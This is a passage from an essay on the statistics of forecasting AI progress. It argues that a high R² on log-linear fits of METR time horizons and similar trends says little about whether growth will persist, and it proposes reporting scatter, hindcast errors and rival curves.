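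The cause is even harder to establish than the break. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* responded to the assessment by separating the ECI by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement about doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's rose by a similar factor only in late 2025. On this reading, each company accelerated once, and Anthropic's acceleration may reflect the same shift to large-scale reasoning training, made later. METR itself thought that factors other than AI assistance had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

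The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If reasoning training caused the change, Anthropic's progress should stay near its new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI systems are increasingly speeding up the research, the rate should keep rising, and other companies that use them heavily should accelerate too.

### Recurring errors

O'Neill and colleagues fitted an exponential to METR's horizons at 80% success, with a doubling time of about seven months, and extended it to 2030. They describe the projected AI systems as about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4, but caution that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. The fit supports a forecast of task length, but inferring 5,000 times the capability from a 5,000-fold increase in task length requires a separate argument, because difficulty does not rise evenly with length.

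All of the errors in the table can occur even when the fit statistics are calculated correctly, and in several cases the original source warned about the problem.

| Error | Case | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a growth rate without pricing its inputs | OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling | About 48,000 times too high for Grok 4 |
| Ignoring a floor outside the fitted range | Straight-line scaling law in the worked example | Predicts 1.1% error instead of 2.6% |
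| Overlooking how people chose the events | Historical milestones | A straight line even if events occur at a constant rate |
| Letting one point set the earlier rate | GPT-4 in the ECI | Speed-up of 2.2 with it, 1.3 without it |
| Inferring a cause from a bend | Anthropic's acceleration | The same scores fit two causes with different futures |
| Treating the index as the thing itself | Task length as capability | "5,000 times as capable" |

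## What a close fit is evidence for

People who back a forecast with an R² rarely spell out how one leads to the other. The argument has four steps:

- (a) The log-linear fit has a high R².
- (b) R² would probably be lower if growth were not exponential.
- (c) A quantity that has grown exponentially will keep growing at the same rate over the forecast period.
- (d) So the line will forecast well.

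Only (c) is an assumption about the future, and R² has almost no bearing on it.

### (a) The fit has a high R²

The claim that a log-linear fit is close is usually true and easy to check with the data, but almost any series with a large range will have a high R-squared. Defenders can reply that a wide range is good experimental practice, and a discussion under shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) explains why.

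A METR chart plots AI systems' average success rate against task length, and a straight line through the points has an R² of 0.83. One reader refitted it without the shortest tasks, which take people less than a minute, and R² fell to 0.51. The slope barely changed, from −0.072 to −0.076 per doubling of task length. A member of the team that built the tasks replied that they had added the short ones to raise R² if the relationship was real. If AI systems had been no better at short tasks, adding them would have lowered R².

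That is a sound way to find out whether task length matters at all. But the 0.51 is more relevant for predicting success on a two-hour task, because a straight line leaves about half of the variation unexplained among tasks longer than a minute.

### (b) R² would be lower if growth were not exponential

Roberts and Pashler argue in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that a good fit alone doesn't show how wide a range of outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how likely those outcomes were, or how firmly the data rule them out. A reader needs all three to know how much the fit should raise confidence in the theory.

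Bayes' rule makes this precise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, evidence changes the probabilities of hypotheses only through the ratio of its likelihoods under each of them. For a trend line,

$$\frac{P(\text{persists} \mid \text{fit})}{P(\text{bends} \mid \text{fit})} = \frac{P(\text{persists})}{P(\text{bends})} \times \frac{P(\text{fit} \mid \text{persists})}{P(\text{fit} \mid \text{bends})}$$

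Suppose an R² of at least 0.90 has a probability of 0.95 if the trend will persist. If growth will bend only after the last reading, the data look just like those of a lasting trend, so the probability is again 0.95. If the bend has already begun, it might be 0.85. When these two cases are equally likely, the probability of such a fit for a trend that is bending or about to bend is 0.90. Someone who started at 50% should then move to

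$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.90} \approx 0.51$$

It would take about 41 independent pieces of evidence of this strength to reach 90%. The probabilities are invented, but they hardly understate the strength of a high R² as evidence, since even a logistic curve that had reached half its ceiling had an R² of 0.998.

R² does much better against other rivals. The next table assumes twelve readings and keeps the probability of 0.95 for a lasting exponential.

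| Rival hypothesis | Probability of an R² of at least 0.90 | Likelihood ratio | An even prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth is bending or about to bend | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| A random walk with no average growth | about 0.04 | about 24 | 96% |
| Linear growth from 1 to 1,000 | close to 0 | very large | close to 100% |
| No trend, only independent scatter | 0.000003 | about 370,000 | over 99.99% |

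If a quantity grows by equal amounts from 1 to 1,000, a straight line fitted to its logarithm has an R² of only 0.57, and ordinary scatter would almost never raise that to 0.90. R² can distinguish linear from exponential growth here only because the range is wide. If the quantity merely doubled, linear growth would have an R² of 0.99 on the log scale.

A close log-linear fit is evidence for exponential growth over linear growth or no growth. It is nearly useless for distinguishing steady exponential growth from a trend that bends, which is the question in most disputes about AI trends.

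Some philosophers have denied that data can support a hypothesis built to fit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes Giere's reason, that such facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". It also gives Howson's counterexample, in which someone draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and proposes that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share among those drawn. The draws both suggested this hypothesis and strongly support it.

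Howson is right, but the example works because we already have good reason to think that the draws are independent and the urn's contents stay the same. Similarly, past data are good evidence for a growth rate if we already have good reason, independent of those data, to expect exponential growth.

### (c) Growth will continue at the same rate

The best defence of this premise is the record of people who extrapolated and were right. An essay from the Hudson Institute argues that journalists and social commentators using simple extrapolations have often predicted the future better than highly skilled scientists and engineers. Farmer and Lafond note that, for several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

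Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts offer more systematic support. When they raised the number of yearly changes behind each forecast from 4 to 16, the errors shrank about as much as they would if each technology had a constant growth rate. If growth rates drifted a lot, adding older data would have made the forecasts worse. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Wright's law only slightly outperformed a plain time trend, so knowing more about the cause didn't help much either.

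*Straight lines on graphs*, by joelbkr of METR, describes how people come to trust extrapolation in AI. They start out suspicious, make their own guesses about the future, and eventually notice that the straight lines predicted it better. joelbkr also starts by assuming that capabilities improve at similar rates across very different kinds of task, even where AI systems are still weak.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* extends the defence by criticising people who keep predicting a plateau. United Nations demographers repeatedly projected that falling birthrates would level off, but the rates kept falling. Forecasters made the same mistake about solar power, as did Ge and colleagues about METR's time horizons. The essay concedes that growth must eventually slow, but argues that there is no reason for it to slow at the moment someone analyses it.

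The essay recommends understanding the process behind a trend where possible. When the causes are unknown, it uses Lindy's law, under which the median remaining lifetime equals the time the trend has already lasted. In the essay's version, a trend that has lasted T years has a probability of T/(T + x) of lasting another x years. If AI's current trend began in 2019 and had lasted seven years, its probability of ending within two more was 2/9, or 22%.

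This calculation does not use R². The result depends entirely on when the trend began, which the essay counts from the last change in the trend's shape. If METR's trend sped up in early 2024, it was only a little over two years old when the essay appeared, and the probability of another change within two years rises to nearly half. Even with the 2019 start date, the trend has only a one-in-three chance of lasting another fourteen years. The calculation also doesn't show whether a change would speed the trend up or slow it down.

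The essay's list of plateaus that were predicted too early is a useful warning, but it includes only forecasts that were wrong in one direction. When OpenAI reported that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, the trend had lasted about six years, and it slowed almost immediately afterward. Estimating how often extrapolation works requires a sample that includes trends like this one.

*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* raises a more basic objection, which is that many companies and industries grow very fast for a few years. If a company with $30 billion in revenue tripled it every year, its revenue would exceed the size of the world economy in less than eight years. Nobody expects this, because we understand what would prevent it. The paper argues that whether AI revenue will keep growing likewise depends on facts about the world that the chart doesn't contain.

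That goes a little too far, since Farmer and Lafond forecast costs quite well from charts alone. But they could do so because they had checked the method on 53 technologies. Their evidence for (c) was the record of similar trends, and the fit of any one line added little.

The record is more useful for judging trends similar to those it contains. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also deviate more from their average rate of change. By their fitted line, a technology whose cost falls about 10% a year typically deviates from its average change by about 10% in any year, while one whose cost falls about 40% a year deviates by a factor of 1.5. The fastest of the 53, DNA sequencing, improved at 0.84 a year in natural logarithms. METR's original AI trend grew at 1.2 in the same units, which is outside the range of the record.

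Knowing what causes the growth can also support a forecast. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads, how soon patients recover and how many people are susceptible can forecast when cases will peak. joelbkr and two co-authors modelled a slowdown in the growth of computing power and found that it could substantially delay AI milestones. An analyst who expects the trend to continue should therefore say whether the money and electricity for more computing power will be available. Known limits also matter. In Astral Codex Ten's account of the airspeed record, for example, ramjet aircraft top out at roughly 3,500 km/h.

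### (d) The line will forecast well

Even if growth stays exponential, a forecast can be poor because the analyst has the wrong rate or starting level. Assuming exponential growth, Moss estimates in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that horizons double every 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. After three years, forecasts from the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of more than six. The starting level is also uncertain. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), puts the usual error in a single system's horizon at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for recent systems.

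Kwa defends the trend by arguing that such errors matter little when horizons range over several orders of magnitude. Whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds makes almost no difference to the growth rate. This is a good argument for the average rate since 2019, but it is less reassuring about recent acceleration, and Kwa passes on a colleague's warning that most of the longest tasks have no measured human times.

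The measured quantity may also change meaning beyond the range of the data. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect the relation between human time and difficulty to hold for tasks longer than those in the current suite. Kwa notes that all of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that take months involve working with other people. Two careful teams could build different sets of month-long tasks and measure quite different trends.

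Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* endorses simple extrapolation in many fields and describes it as relatively reliable for tasks AI can already do with some competence. For tasks AI can't yet do, there is little or no past performance to extrapolate from. According to the essay, most of AI's future economic value will come from such tasks, so forecasters who look only at existing trends would underestimate it. A forecast can therefore predict benchmark results accurately and still mislead an employer or a government.

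### What R² does support

A high R² is good evidence that the average growth rate over the window is well determined. For n readings with independent scatter, the standard error of the slope as a share of the slope is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-R^2}{R^2(n-2)}}$$

With twelve readings, the standard error of the fitted slope is 4.5% of the slope when R² is 0.98 and 11% when it is 0.90. For a seven-month doubling time, an error of 4.5% is about ten days either way. The real uncertainty is larger if the quantity grew by random steps.

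A close fit also means that a starting value, a doubling time and a typical scatter can summarize a whole table of readings, which makes the line useful for estimating missing values. If a series grew a thousandfold with an R² of 0.98, an estimate for a missing year would typically be off by a factor of about 1.3.

A low R² can be more informative than a high one. In the Bayes example, an R² below 0.90 has a probability of 0.05 if the trend will persist and 0.10 if it is bending or about to bend. Such a value would lower the probability that the trend will persist from 50% to 33%, whereas a high R² raised it only to 51%. An analyst who finds a low R² for a quantity that has grown a lot should therefore re-examine the data.

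### What to report instead

A report should give the scatter first, as a factor, so that readers can compare it with the accuracy they need. It should then give the forecast error at several distances ahead, from a hindcast or, better, from forecasts published before the data arrived. A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher illustrates why advance forecasts are better evidence. One person sees 99 coin tosses, writes them down and guesses the hundredth. Another writes down all 100 in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person's hundredth call far more, because the earlier success suggests a reliable method.

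Even people who favour extrapolation care how far ahead it extends. Armstrong (2001), in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, calls the method reliable, objective and inexpensive, but most of the planning uses he lists extend no more than two years ahead, with population forecasts among the exceptions.

A claim should also include forecasts from two or three rival curves. Moss's four curves gave these dates for horizons of one month and 125 years.

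| Growth of the horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Faster than exponential (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Faster than exponential (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The choice of curve can matter even among accelerating curves. Kwa notes that in the AI Futures Project's model of AI timelines, changing one setting for how quickly growth accelerates can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

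Finally, readers need to know the number of independent points, which may be much smaller than the number on the chart. If neighbouring residuals have a correlation of ρ, n readings determine the growth rate about as well as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones, so twelve readings with a correlation of 0.5 count as four. joelbkr puts METR's effective total at about 20, too few to reliably distinguish a change in trend from noise. Each point can also depend on few measurements. The frontier moved from about one hour to four hours during 2025, and shash42 counted only 14 tasks in that range in METR's data.

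When a decision depends on crossing a threshold, a probability is more useful than a predicted date. Farmer and Lafond compared solar panels with a hypothetical competitor that cost a third as much in 2013. If the competitor's price never changes, their formula gives solar a 17% chance of being cheaper after six years, 50% after eleven and about 70% after sixteen.

A typical sentence that relies on R² might read:

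> AI time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019 (R² = 0.98), so AI systems will be able to do month-long tasks by the end of 2028.

With the figures now available, it could become:

Across 12 frontier AI systems released between February 2019 and April 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months and were typically within a factor of 1.4 of the trend line. Forecasts that extended this rate from the last system were too low by a factor of 2.4 after ten months and, on a new set of tasks, by a factor of about 3 after nineteen months. In early 2026, curves that fitted the data equally well implied that AI systems would reach month-long tasks in late 2027, in 2028, or almost never. Only 14 tasks covered the range in which the best systems improved during 2025.

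The R² could still go in brackets after the scatter, provided that the range and the number of points are there too.
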